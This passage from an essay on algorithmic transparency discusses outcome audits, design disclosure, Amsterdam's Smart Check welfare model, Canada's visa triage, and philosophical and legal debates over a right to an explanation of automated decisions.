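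Their alternative has three steps. Analysts use all the available information, including possible proxies, to estimate the risk that a decision is meant to address. They then compare how decision-makers treat members of different groups at the same estimated risk. Finally, they calculate how wrong the estimates would have to be to change the result.

Researchers applied this method to 2.2 million pedestrian stops by New York police between 2008 and 2011. People made these decisions, but the method works for software too. Officers frisked 44% of the white people they stopped, 57% of the Black people and 58% of the Hispanic people. After adjusting for every recorded detail, the gap in frisk rates between white people and the other two groups was only 3 to 4 percentage points. Among people equally likely to be carrying a weapon, it was about 15 points. Some details officers recorded, such as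 "furtive movements", correlated with race but predicted weapons poorly, so adjusting for them concealed much of the disparity.

Like a lender, the police see only some of the outcomes, because they don't find out whether the people they didn't frisk had weapons. Jung and colleagues therefore had to use the frisks that took place to estimate the risk, and only 1.7% of those turned up a weapon. They found that the gaps would remain large even if their estimates were wrong by half that rate on average.

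Adjusting for risk is a better test than adjusting for everything, but it treats any factor as justified to the extent that it predicts the outcome. If the lender's 12-point deduction for D exactly matched the extra risk in D, the risk-adjusted gap in the scores would be zero, but people could still disagree about whether the deduction was fair.

### When an auditor needs an explanation

Suppose the auditor has confirmed that the lender's new model wrongly refuses too many minority applicants. The cause might be a term for the applicant's district, a label based on staff habits, or a bug that fills in a debt of 20 whenever someone leaves the debt box blank. The lender could make the false positive rates match without knowing the cause, by raising the threshold for refusing minority applicants. But if the cause was the bug, it would still harm everyone who left the box blank. The adjustment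 would also treat applicants with the same predicted risk differently because of their ethnicity, which may be unlawful.

An auditor who already suspects a cause can often test it from outside, as Obermeyer and colleagues did with spending. If the auditor has no suspected cause, an explanation program can help narrow the search. *A United States Fair Lending Perspective on Machine Learning* describes how developers can estimate how much each input contributes to a model's accuracy and to a disparity. They can then remove inputs that add little accuracy but greatly widen the disparity, and look for a less discriminatory model that predicts about as well. They can check whether the change worked with a new outcome audit.

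The British benefits model shows why people may still want to look inside a model after an audit. The published figures didn't show whether the model used nationality. The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of European citizens in the UK, raised this with the department and visited it. The IMA reports in *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) that the information it saw was classified, but that it was assured that "nationality, or similar, is not a risk factor in the model". It closed the case without further action.

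Even if the model doesn't use nationality, something must account for the audit's 2.27 ratio, perhaps an input that correlates with nationality. The phrase "or similar" suggests that IMA considered such inputs, but outsiders can't check which ones. IMA also concluded that European citizens face no increased risk of disadvantage, but the published ratio covers all non-UK nationals, with no separate figure for Europeans.

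### Knowing the effects before people feel them

Outcome audits are probably the most direct source of prospective value transparency. An applicant who reads that the model would refuse 40% of reliable minority borrowers and 17% of reliable majority borrowers learns about an effect she cares about, whatever the designers intended. The figures would also reflect an unintended shortcut, such as the ruler in the skin photographs, if it caused errors among the people studied.

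But an audit of outcomes relies on evidence from people the system has already assessed. To find problems before launch, the lender can test the model on old records or run it on new applications without acting on the results. Old records describe only people who got loans, and neither test shows how applicants will respond once the model is in use. If the lender refuses most people in district D, local shops may lose customers and default on their own loans, which would make the model's low ratings for the district look correct. Amsterdam ran a live pilot of its welfare model and found biases that earlier tests had not predicted.

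Auditors also have to think of an effect before they can measure it. A lender's auditor who compares refusals by ethnicity won't notice that the model mainly turns away night-shift workers unless someone suggests checking for that. A good result also doesn't last indefinitely, because applicants change and developers update their models. DWP promised to retrain its model because of what the audit found, and once it does, the ratios it published in 2025 will describe a model that is no longer in use.

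## Disclosing design choices and the values behind them

An outcome audit can show that a lender refuses 40% of reliable minority borrowers, but not whether anyone at the lender considered a different model. Only the people who built the system can supply that information. Selbst and Barocas want them to document the values and constraints that shaped their view of the problem, how these affected the model, and how the model's outputs feed into final decisions. In Nyrup's terms, such documentation mainly provides retrospective value transparency.

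### What designers can put on record

For the lender's original formula, a short entry might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Goal | Lend to people who are likely to repay |
| Target variable | Three missed payments within twelve months of the loan |
| Rejected alternatives | Default at any time during the loan (records too short); a formula without district (worse forecasts) |
| Costs of errors | A bad loan counts four times as much as a wrongful refusal, based on the lender's accounts |
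| Fairness measure | Equal precision: refusals should be correct equally often for minority and majority applicants |

None of this is visible in the formula. An applicant who reads the entry learns that the lender considered leaving out district but kept it, and that the four-to-one ratio covers the lender's money but not what a refused borrower loses. She can't tell that the formula puts minority applicants 7.2 points behind, because the entry lists only decisions, not their results.

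In *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, Kroll (2018) argues that no system is wholly inscrutable, because somebody decided that it was fit for a purpose and had reasons for thinking so. Even if nobody can follow a neural network's calculations, its owner can explain who set the requirements, which alternatives they rejected, and how they know the system meets those requirements. Kroll would also ask whether a harmful outcome occurred under every alternative or only under some. If a formula without district had forecast almost as well and left a much smaller gap, the lender could have avoided most of the gap with little loss of accuracy.

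In safety-critical engineering, developers write assurance cases, documents meant to convince a sceptical expert that a system works as intended. Many software teams work in quick cycles and leave few such records. Kroll thinks people should be suspicious of any poorly documented system that significantly affects them.

Organisations publish design information in several forms. Model cards, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019, accompany a finished model and list its intended use, its data and its performance for different groups. In an impact assessment, ideally done before launch, an organisation predicts whom a system might harm and says how it will respond. Public registers list many systems, so citizens and journalists can at least find out that a system exists.

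The quality of these documents varies. In April 2024, Amsterdam's register entry for a tool to detect illegal holiday rentals described the type of algorithm and the steps taken to stop it from fitting its training data too closely. The entry gave no accuracy figure, so a reader couldn't tell whether those steps had worked.

### Design publicity

The philosophers Michele Loi, Andrea Ferrario and Eleonora Viganò proposed in 2021 that organisations should disclose results along with intentions. They call their proposal *design publicity*: giving the public what it needs to debate whether a system's decisions are justified. They explain an algorithm by its purpose, much as one might explain that a chair has four legs because its designer wanted it to be stable. An organisation would disclose four things:

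- the goal, and any limits on pursuing it, such as avoiding discrimination
- how the designers translated the goal and limits into something measurable
- how well the system performs by those measures, and on what data
- evidence that the organisation applies the same rule to everyone

Loi and colleagues' main example is a stadium whose owners are considering face recognition to keep out terrorists. The vendor would disclose that it trained the system to treat admitting a terrorist as no worse than turning away an ordinary fan. It would also disclose that it defined fairness as equal error rates across races and genders, and publish the rates it achieved. A security expert could then object to weighting the two errors equally, and an ethicist could object to the definition of fairness. They want this kind of criticism and expect designers to revise their choices in response.

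How designers translate a goal into a measurable definition matters even when the goal seems clear. An airline that wants to predict which customers it is losing could count as lost everyone who brought in no revenue for a year, or only those who also took no flights. Someone who flies only on free promotional tickets is a lost customer under the first definition but not under the second.

The last item on the list concerns how people use the system. A hospital that allocates a scarce treatment by lottery but makes an exception for the head physician's son is using a fair procedure unfairly. Loi and colleagues think software can prove that an organisation followed the same rule each time, even if nobody can understand the rule. Retraining a model changes the rule, so they want organisations to announce and justify any retraining.

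Information about design can also correct a misleading explanation of a single decision. If a lender told an applicant that she would have got the loan had she been white, she would reasonably suspect discrimination. But the lender might have included race to equalise error rates between groups, which she could discover only by learning about the design.

One weakness of the proposal is its focus on the algorithm. If loan officers overrule refusals mostly for majority applicants, a model with equal error rates will still lead to unequal lending. To reveal this, the lender would have to publish results for its final decisions as well as for the model.

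### Whether experts should disclose their values

The idea that experts should declare their values comes from the philosophy of science. Heather Douglas wanted scientists to be explicit about their value judgements so that the public could influence those judgements. Kevin Elliott adds that disclosure warns people if relying on a result would promote values they reject, and may help them rework the result to suit their own priorities. For example, randomised trials are good at measuring a policy's average effect but show little about who gained and who lost. If researchers run mostly such trials, a minister who cares about the worst-off will lack the evidence she needs, perhaps without realising why.

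The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen objects that experts often can't give outsiders their real reasons, because part of what they know is trained judgement that they can't fully put into words. If they have to justify themselves to people without that training, they may invent reasons that sound good, or do only what is easy to defend. The lender's analyst might choose equal precision because she can explain it in one sentence, even though she thinks another measure is fairer. This is a serious risk, but outsiders can test some of the reasons that software designers give. If the lender claims that leaving out district made its forecasts worse, an auditor can build versions with and without district and compare their forecasts.

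Andrew Schroeder objects that someone who learns that a scientist's values differ from her own still doesn't know what the scientist would have concluded with hers. Similarly, an applicant who thinks that four to one is too harsh can't work out whether she would have got the loan at two to one. Schroeder would prefer scientists to rely on democratic values, meaning those of the public or its representatives, than to use their personal values and disclose them. Relying on democratic values suits a welfare office better than a private lender, and a majority's values can be unjust to a minority. An agency would also still need to disclose the values it used, since citizens can't otherwise check that they were the public's.

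In *Seeing without knowing*, Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford question the more basic assumption that seeing a system lets people understand and govern it. They describe ten limitations of transparency as an ideal. Even Kroll, who is far more hopeful about documentation, accepts that authorities may have all the information they need and still fail to act.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tested many of these ideas on a system called Smart Check, which it began designing in 2019. When someone in the city applies for welfare, a caseworker decides whether to send the application to investigators, who can demand bank statements and visit the applicant's home. Smart Check was supposed to take over that decision. The city had reason to be careful, because the Dutch government resigned in 2021 after authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of child-benefit fraud, partly on the basis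 of an algorithm.

The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports requested Amsterdam's code and documents in 2023. In *The Limits of Ethical AI*, its journalists recall that the city released everything immediately, while other agencies had made them wait months or years for such material. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* reports that the city wanted to investigate fewer people, reject a higher share of those it investigated, avoid bias and outperform its caseworkers. The algorithm was meant to predict whether an application was "investigation worthy", a label the city admitted was open to interpretation.

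The model was an explainable boosting machine, an algorithm that lets people see how each input affects the score. It used 15 inputs, including an applicant's assets and previous benefits, and flagged anyone who scored above 0.56. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies for them, such as postcodes.

They also chose a fairness measure and gave their reasons. Because an unnecessary investigation can be distressing, they wanted to spread that burden evenly, so that the model would wrongly flag the same share of each group. They rejected the idea of equalising the share of flags that were wrong, which they thought was too narrowly concerned with efficiency. The first version of the model produced these results:

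| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group (the city's measure) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those with nothing to investigate (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on the first two measures and better on the third. The first two are connected:

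share of the group wrongly flagged = share with nothing to investigate × false positive rate

The share of each group wrongly flagged is the share with nothing to investigate multiplied by the share of those people who were flagged. This is 0.403 × 0.439 = 17.7% for non-Dutch applicants and 0.530 × 0.259 = 13.7% for Dutch applicants. Even if the city had met its standard by wrongly flagging 14% of each group, a non-Dutch applicant with nothing to investigate would have had a 35% chance of being flagged (0.14/0.403), compared with 26% for a Dutch applicant in the same position (0.14/0.530). Readers can check this and object to the city's choice because they know both the measure and the figures.

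The city also consulted the Participation Council, a committee of up to 15 benefit recipients and advocates. According to the city's account on openresearch.amsterdam, the designers told the committee about the model's purpose, data and bias analysis in late 2021. In March 2022, the committee asked the city to stop. It objected to the use of age and the lack of democratic control, and considered the use of so much personal data disproportionate, since only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The designers removed age and some other inputs but continued with the project. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that members of the elected city council learned of the planned pilot only in the month it was due to begin. The committee saw a great deal and could change the list of inputs, but it could not change the decision to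 go ahead. This falls well short of what Schroeder asks for and supports Ananny and Crawford's doubts.

Before the pilot, the city tried the model on about a year of recent applications, without consequences for the applicants. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with non-Western nationalities as people with Western ones. It also wrongly flagged men more often than women. Caseworkers, by contrast, wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

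The designers responded by reweighting the training data. Among past applications that had deserved investigation, they gave more weight to those from Western nationals and less to those from non-Western nationals. Among applications that hadn't deserved it, they did the reverse. The retrained model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants. But the gap between the two groups grew in the share of flags that were wrong, and the gap between full-time parents and everyone else also grew.

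In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the corrected model in a live pilot. Lighthouse Reports found that it now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. It also led to more investigations, and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved them. The journalists suggest that the threshold was too low. More than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", while caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people. Raising the threshold would have meant fewer flags, but nobody has explained why the bias changed direction. With so few applications, some of the change could be due to chance.

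The city gives a different account on openresearch.amsterdam, where it reports that the model seemed to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports has published its data and code, which makes its version easier to check. But privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so city staff ran the journalists' tests and returned only totals. They also couldn't fully reproduce some of their own earlier results.

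In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot because the city could not rule out discrimination. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte. Caseworkers went back to choosing whom to investigate, although the city had found in its own analysis that they were biased too.

Residents would learn little of this from the public register. The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, last changed in September 2025, marks Smart Check as out of use but still includes the claims that the model treats almost all groups more equally than existing practice and chooses cases better than staff do. It contains no results from the pilot, so a reader could easily conclude that Amsterdam gave up a fairer and more accurate system for no reason.

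### What designers know and what they don't

Nyrup concludes that disclosing designers' motives works well for problem formulation, partly for inductive risk, and hardly at all for specification gaming. Smart Check largely supports this.

Designers usually know what they set out to predict and why. Members of the Participation Council didn't need to understand boosting machines to ask whether looking for errors was worth the intrusion. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, asked why it didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. The council members and de Zwart were objecting to the algorithm's goal, which the city had made clear.

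Asking designers to list the alternatives they rejected may reveal more than asking them to state their values. The staff of the car-finance project that Passi and Barocas observed might not have been able to say what their values were, but they could have explained why they switched from dealers' decisions to credit scores. An outsider could have worked out from that explanation who would lose.

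Designers can disclose how they handled inductive risk, including how they weighted errors and which fairness measure they used, but this wouldn't reveal biased labels, such as findings that reflect investigators' prejudices. The makers of the health-care software that Obermeyer and colleagues studied could have said truthfully that they predicted spending because the data were plentiful. That would have given critics a useful clue, but someone would still have had to check the scores against medical records to find the racial disparity.

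Specification gaming is even harder to disclose, because designers may not know about it. Even if the developers of the Stanford skin-cancer classifier had been completely frank about their goals, they could not have disclosed its reliance on rulers before anyone noticed it. Smart Check's change of direction may have had another cause, but it created the same problem. Before the pilot, an honest description of the correction would have led people to expect equal treatment.

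Kroll objects to claims that a system's effects were unforeseeable because he thinks they excuse its failures in advance. He calls it malpractice to use inadequate technology. That is a reasonable view of who is responsible, but the people responsible for a hidden fault may still be unable to describe it. Kroll also wants organisations to measure their systems in use, so he disagrees with Nyrup less than it seems.

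Designers can at least disclose which groups they tested for bias. After the investigation came out, a spokesperson for Amsterdam said that the city's bias analysis had not considered whether applicants had children. If the register entry had listed the groups the city tested, parents could have noticed that they were not on the list and asked for a test before the pilot.

### Canada's visa triage

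Journalists with programming skills spent eight months analysing Smart Check, but most people who want to understand a decision about themselves have far less help. Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) studied disclosure from the perspective of such people in *Is This Not Enough?*, using a Canadian system that sorts temporary visa applications by complexity. The system can automatically find an applicant eligible, but only officers can refuse a visa, and they make the final decision in every case.

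Canada's immigration department has published an impact assessment and an outside review of the system. The assessment contains 65 questions about risk, only nine of which require a long answer, and 41 about reducing that risk. It rates the system's overall impact as moderate, the second of four levels, and its impact on rights and freedoms as "little to no impact". It mentions bias tests and audit trails but gives little detail about which facts count or how the system determines complexity, and many of the supporting documents are not public.

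The reviewers praised the department for using a decision tree, a model that sorts cases through a series of simple questions. They recommended trying more complex models too, but the department kept the tree because it was easier to explain. The need to explain the model influenced its design, as Nguyen would expect, but applicants still can't see the tree.

Das and colleagues compared these documents with discussions among applicants on Reddit. One post concerned a traveller with a layover of about four hours in Canada. An officer refused him a visa partly because of his finances, although the traveller had reported having 1,500 Canadian dollars for the stop. The poster asked whether that was not enough, and others guessed about bank balances, nationality and whether a US visa would help. The impact assessment refers to bias testing by gender but has little on nationality or wealth. Another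 applicant reported that the official processing time had risen from around 210 days to over 390, and a pregnant woman worried that her parents would not get visas in time to help her.

These posts aren't a representative sample, and only about 5% of the 3,227 collected were in groups specifically about temporary visas. They are also weak evidence about the algorithm, since officers make all the refusals. An applicant with a copy of the decision tree still wouldn't know why an officer had turned her down. But the system affects who gets a quick approval, and therefore who waits. Das and colleagues add that applicants who have to guess at the criteria may tailor or misstate their evidence, which gives officers more to check and can delay later applicants.

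## What is owed to the person decided about

If visa applicants have to guess at an officer's criteria, it doesn't follow that anyone owes them more information. A government or a lender might publish its design choices to avoid a scandal, even if keeping them private wouldn't wrong any particular applicant. Philosophers and courts have therefore asked whether people are entitled to an explanation of decisions made about them, and if so, what it has to include.

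### Informed self-advocacy

In *The Right to Explanation* (2022), the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues that people often have a right to an explanation. She treats rights as limits on what powerful decision-makers may do. To establish one, she has to show that people share an important interest that is under threat, that the right protects this interest better than the alternatives, and that the burdens it imposes are tolerable.

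Vredenburgh is concerned with people's interest in *informed self-advocacy*, which consists of three abilities: to influence the rules (representation), to adapt to them (agency), and to get mistakes and unfairness corrected (accountability). Josef K. in Kafka's *The Trial* has none of these. He never learns the charge against him, so he can't contest it and couldn't have avoided it. Vredenburgh sees something similar in Washington, D.C., which introduced a complex, proprietary model in 2009 to help decide which teachers to fire. The teachers could find nobody to explain it to them.

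The right applies to institutions in which some people have authority over others who can't reasonably stay out. A lender could qualify in a society where people need credit to study or buy a home. It would then owe applicants two kinds of explanation:

- A *rule-based normative explanation* gives the rule and the main reasons for it. For example: "We deduct 12 points for an address in D because more loans have failed there." People need this to object to the rule or to its use in their case.
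- A *rule-based causal explanation* gives the rule and describes what generally helps people to satisfy it. For example: "We deduct a point for every thousand of debt, and people who pay off old debts first are less likely to default." People need this to plan.

The causal explanation differs from a counterfactual because it is about borrowers rather than the model. Vredenburgh wants people to learn what makes someone a safer borrower, as well as which number to change.

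Vredenburgh argues that evidence that something is wrong isn't enough for applicants, because they may not recognise it as evidence. Kyle Behm applied for a series of low-skilled service jobs in 2012 and 2013 and got none of them, although he was qualified. Each application involved a personality test. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result, and he had been diagnosed with bipolar disorder about 18 months earlier. His father, a retired lawyer, saw possible discrimination and filed a complaint. Applicants in Behm's position whose fathers weren't lawyers would have had the same evidence, but probably wouldn't have recognised it as evidence of anything. An applicant who hears that an employer rejected her because of her credit score is in a similar position if she doesn't know that the employer treats the score as a sign of trustworthiness, which it may not be.

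Sometimes people can see why a decision is wrong from the rule alone, without an account of their own case. The Australian government used a program that looked for welfare overpayments by spreading a person's yearly income evenly over every fortnight. Suppose someone earned 26,000 dollars in six months of seasonal work and claimed benefits for the other six. The program would assign 1,000 dollars of income to each fortnight in which she had earned nothing, and send her a debt notice. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people could see why their notices were wrong.

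The main difficulty is giving people an explanation they can use without spending too much. A simple explanation may leave out what matters, a detailed one may be too hard to use, and tailoring one to each person would be expensive. Vredenburgh proposes requiring only a high-level description of the rules, but giving people free access to experts, much as welfare claimants have caseworkers. When Indiana automated its welfare system, claimants received notices citing "failure to cooperate" and no longer had a caseworker who could tell them which signature was missing. An expert who sees many files can also notice patterns that no single applicant could. If forty people from D brought their refusals to the same adviser, she might suspect the district rule even if it appeared in none of their letters.

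For neural networks, Vredenburgh relies partly on simpler models that imitate the original, which is risky because they can misrepresent it. She accepts that some systems will be hard to summarize accurately. She would rule out high-stakes systems that impose harms or decide on entitlements if people have no chance to understand their rules. She is more lenient about systems that distribute benefits, such as jobs, where it matters more that no applicant understands the rules much better than another.

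### Duties of consideration

Vredenburgh's argument is about what decision subjects can do with information. Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023) start instead from how the decision-maker treats those subjects. In *What we owe to decision-subjects*, they argue that decision-makers owe people *duties of consideration*, and that using an automated system sometimes violates these duties.

Some of the duties are epistemic, meaning they concern how a decision-maker forms beliefs about a person. The paper distinguishes accuracy, ignored evidence and morally inadmissible evidence. The lender could fail on accuracy by using debt figures that are months old. It could ignore available evidence if an applicant sent proof of a permanent job and the formula had no input for it. It would rely on inadmissible evidence if it counted her ethnicity against her, and perhaps also her district.

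Other duties are practical and concern what the decision-maker does with those beliefs, including the rule for turning them into a decision. A lender might violate such a duty, even with perfect forecasts, by setting a threshold that reflects only its own losses and ignores what a wrongful refusal does to an applicant.

Opacity matters on this view because a lender that doesn't know what its model responds to can't easily tell whether it is relying on something inadmissible. But in the summary of an earlier talk, *What We Owe to Decision Subjects*, Basl, Behrends and Grant (2021) hold that due consideration only sometimes requires a transparent system, and that the kind and degree of transparency required depend on what is at stake.

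The two approaches give different verdicts on an applicant from D with an income of 20 and a debt of 6. She scores 32 and would have scored 44 at any other address, which the lender would also have refused, so knowing about the district rule wouldn't have helped her get this loan. But if district is inadmissible evidence, the lender still failed to consider her properly. The approaches also suggest that different people need to know about the rule. A lender could find and remove an inadmissible input by inspecting its own model, without telling applicants anything, but applicants need to know about the input to advocate for themselves.

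The idea of inadmissible evidence is useful for thinking about bias, but deciding whether a person's district should count requires a separate argument about which evidence is inadmissible.

### Whether a general right is needed, or possible

Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, argue that in most cases there is no such right. They consider several versions, including a right to an explanation of a single bureaucratic decision and a right to a higher-level explanation of a whole system. They argue that each is superfluous, impossible to satisfy, or worse than some alternative at giving people what they want from it. They accept that occasionally only an explanation would reveal an unjustified decision, but consider these cases too rare and scattered to support a right.

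Outcome audits support part of this argument, since an auditor can find a gap between ethnic groups in the lender's decisions without explaining any individual refusal. The rarity of errors supports it less. Suppose a lender refuses 20,000 people a year, 100 of them because of a wrong figure in their file. If the errors fall evenly on both ethnic groups, an audit comparing the groups will show no gap. Nobody knows in advance who the 100 are, so the lender would have to explain all 20,000 refusals to help them. Karlan and Kugelberg could reply that applicants need only a copy of their data. That would be enough for a form with two boxes, but someone with hundreds of entries in her file needs to know which ones to check.

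In *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* (2023), the philosopher Elanor Taylor doubts that automated systems can supply the explanations people want. Taylor starts from the idea that identifying something that made a difference to an event at least partly explains it. It may be impossible to identify reliably what made a difference to a complex model's decision. Even if an ideal investigator could find these factors in principle, that wouldn't help, because the point is for actual people to use them.

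Even a correct explanation may not be enough. Suppose a bank tells Taylor that it refused her a mortgage because she had no long-term loan history. She could reasonably ask why that counted. Loan history might indicate how responsibly people handle credit, or it might only be correlated with wealth, in which case using it could entrench existing inequality. To judge whether the decision was fair, she needs to know why the bank used this factor. But Taylor thinks it may not make sense to ask an automated system for its reasons, any more than to ask a cloud why it rained on her. She recommends judging systems by their outcomes instead.

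Taylor acknowledges that the people who run a system have reasons, but she replies that companies usually keep these hidden too. That seems to be an argument for a right to explanation, since a law can compel a company to disclose reasons it is merely keeping secret. Taylor also warns that taking the demand seriously would mean scrutinising banks, hospitals and governments far more closely than anyone ever scrutinised bank managers. Vredenburgh answers that employment, administrative and credit law already require many explanations, which suggests that the burden is manageable.

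Cordasco and Véliz (*Journal of Business Ethics*, 2026) challenge the argument from self-advocacy. They argue that an explanation is useful for self-advocacy only if it is reliable, meaning that it tracks the truth, and verifiable, meaning that others can check it. Both requirements conflict with accuracy in open-ended settings, where decision-makers have to discover the right criteria as they go. For example, a company looking for someone to invent a new product may not know what it wants until it meets the candidates. If it has to give reasons that outsiders can check, it may fall back on exam results and years of experience and miss the best person. Cordasco and Véliz find the same conflict in human decisions and AI systems, and conclude that self-advocacy can't support a general right to detailed explanations.

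The objection is weaker against a lender, which can specify in advance that it wants borrowers who repay. A readable formula may then forecast about as well as an opaque one. Cordasco and Véliz also accept that people are sometimes owed detailed explanations on the separate grounds of legality, fairness and trust. Suspected discrimination would raise questions of legality and fairness, so someone who accepts their whole argument could still demand an explanation of the district rule.

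### Justifying a decision without explaining it

Another proposal is to give people a justification instead. It depends on a distinction between two kinds of reasons. A *motivating reason* is what moves someone to act. A *normative reason* counts in favour of an act, whether or not it moved anyone. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, give the example of John, who donates blood because he wants a free test for a disease he may have caught. This motivating reason fully explains his donation but doesn't justify it, because he could have gone to his doctor without putting anyone else at risk.

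Babic and Cohen had already criticised methods such as LIME and SHAP as rationalisations. In the new paper, Babic and colleagues argue that these methods are supposed to provide motivating reasons but can't. They don't provide good normative reasons either, since fitting a simple model to a complicated one involves no moral reasoning. Suppose a hospital's model places a patient called Tom low in the queue for a kidney. He couldn't learn from a list of attributions whether that was right. Babic and colleagues think he is owed an argument about how much he and others need a kidney, how likely each transplant is to succeed, how long the patients would live afterwards, and whether the process kept race and religion out. People have to make this argument, because facts about a model can't determine which moral principles to apply.

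Babic and colleagues conclude that people can trust a model that is reliable and justifiable even if nobody can explain it. They compare this to an appeal in court. An appeal judge checks whether the trial judge made legal errors and gave sound reasons, but doesn't try to find out what really motivated the decision, even though the trial judge may be a former prosecutor who is sympathetic to the police. Doctors similarly trust paracetamol because of trials and regulators, although nobody fully understands how it relieves pain. Understanding can even reduce trust. If patients learned that an otherwise fair formula for allocating organs penalised anyone who drove a red sports car, they would rightly trust it less.

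The proposal rightly puts fairness first, but a decision can apparently be justifiable and still have a discriminatory cause. The lender could justify refusing the applicant from D, who has an income of 44 and a debt of 6, by arguing that people on modest incomes shouldn't add to their debts. A reviewer who saw only her file might accept that. But the lender would approve someone outside D with the same finances, who would score 56, so caution about debt can't explain the difference. Todd Baker's rejection raised the same problem, since the language model accepted the same résumé from Tamika Williams.

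A justification therefore has to hold for comparable people as well as for the person who asked. Babic and colleagues would probably agree, because they want to justify processes and overall distributions too. In one of their examples, the kidney queue puts 50 white patients, all older and in poor health, ahead of 50 younger, healthier Black patients. They find this order hard to justify, but suggest that someone might try if it had been random. A fair shuffle would produce that split about once in 10²⁹ attempts, so anyone who saw the queue should reject the claim that it was random. A justification that appeals to the process can be false, and the pattern of outcomes is evidence of whether it is.

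Causes matter more directly in their discussion of a flu outbreak. A hospital decides to treat the sickest patients first, and then finds that it refuses Black patients four times as often as white ones. The policy may still be justified if the white patients really are sicker, but it may not be if the hospital is worse at recognising illness in Black patients. Whether the policy is justified therefore depends on why the gap exists. The hospital needs some kind of causal explanation, though it might find one without looking inside a model, by checking its measure of sickness against independent medical records.

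The comparison with appeals also has an exception. Babic and colleagues grant that evidence of a bribe would matter to an appeal judge even if an honest judge could have reached the same verdict. Racial prejudice seems at least as relevant. A person can therefore have a complaint about what caused a decision even when someone else can give a good argument for the result.

### The charge of a double standard

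If hidden causes count against automated decisions, they count against human decisions too. The philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues argue that people often demand more transparency from software than any person could provide. A loan officer may form an impression within seconds from an applicant's clothes and haircut, yet sincerely believe that the decision was based on income. People are often wrong about their own motives and good at inventing reasons afterwards. When they explain an important decision, they typically name one or two decisive factors and defend the decision in a few sentences.

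Zerilli and colleagues think that software should meet roughly this standard. They support some form of a right to explanation, but disagree that the ideal is to see a system's inner workings. They criticise a British House of Lords committee that wanted regulators to be able to require more transparent AI systems in areas such as medicine and finance, even if those systems were less accurate. Such a rule could keep out better tools while human experts continued to give reasons that nobody could verify.

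Karlan and Kugelberg also object that defenders of the right to an explanation demand more justification for automated decisions than for similar areas of policy. Vredenburgh largely avoids this objection because her argument covers any institution in which people need to advocate for themselves. By her argument, a lender whose officers apply secret written rules by hand would owe the same explanations.

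Others defend a double standard. Taylor cites Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh as arguing that automated systems should be more transparent than people. One reason in favour is scale, since a lender's formula takes 12 points from everyone in D, while a prejudiced loan officer affects only the people who come to one desk. Software is also easier to test than a loan officer, so the higher standard is achievable.

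Uwe Peters, another philosopher, questions whether humans and software are equally opaque. When people give reasons for a decision, they often regulate their later conduct to fit those reasons. Suppose a loan officer tells an applicant that he refused her because her debt was above 5,000. Even if the real cause was a vague dislike, he is now under some pressure to refuse the next applicant with that debt, or to explain the difference, so his stated reason may become true of his later decisions. A LIME explanation has no such effect on the model it describes, but applicants who are used to human reasons may assume that it does.

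This difference is real, but the officer can still act on prejudice by applying the debt rule strictly to people he dislikes and finding exceptions for everyone else. A lender can also choose to bind itself to the reasons in its letters. Its managers could promise that nobody with a debt below 5,000 would lose a loan because of debt, and change the software whenever it broke that promise. But this would depend on the managers, and an explanation program gives them no incentive to start.

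### From explaining to contesting

An explanation is of limited use to someone who can't act on it. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) gives the example of a loan applicant who learns that a lender refused her because of her short credit history and high debt-to-income ratio, but who may have no means of showing that the decision was wrong. The paper proposes giving people access to evidence before a dispute reaches court, for example during an administrative appeal. Vredenburgh also accepts that people can't use an explanation to overturn a decision without an appeals process, but adds that such a process is of little use to people who don't know whether they have grounds to appeal.

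Contesting a decision differs from *recourse*, the usual term for changing one's circumstances to get a better decision. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) treats the two as counterparts and criticizes computer scientists for studying recourse much more. An applicant who pays off her debt and reapplies is using recourse. If she proves that she had paid it off before she first applied, she is contesting the decision, because she is arguing that the lender should have approved her without any change in her circumstances.

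How much a counterfactual helps the applicant depends on what she wants to contest, a question that *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) examines. The lender's letter about debt would help her correct a wrong figure, but not challenge the district rule. A letter that mentioned her address would help her challenge the rule. But if the lender replied that loans in D fail more often, she would need repayment records to test that claim, and figures on who lives in D to show whom the rule burdens. The lender has the repayment records, but an individual applicant is unlikely to have either the records or the figures.

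### What European law requires

European Union law gives applicants some of these entitlements. *The Legal Architecture of Explainability by Design* (Loredan, 2026) describes the right to an explanation under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, as fundamental but controversial. The right is controversial partly because the regulation never states it in one clear sentence.

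Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if these have legal or similarly significant effects. There are exceptions, such as when the decision is necessary for a contract or the person has explicitly consented. In those two cases, the organisation must still let the person ask for a human to intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision. The GDPR mentions "an explanation of the decision reached" only in a recital, part of the introductory text, which isn't binding. Some legal scholars argue that the right to contest a decision still implies a right to an explanation.

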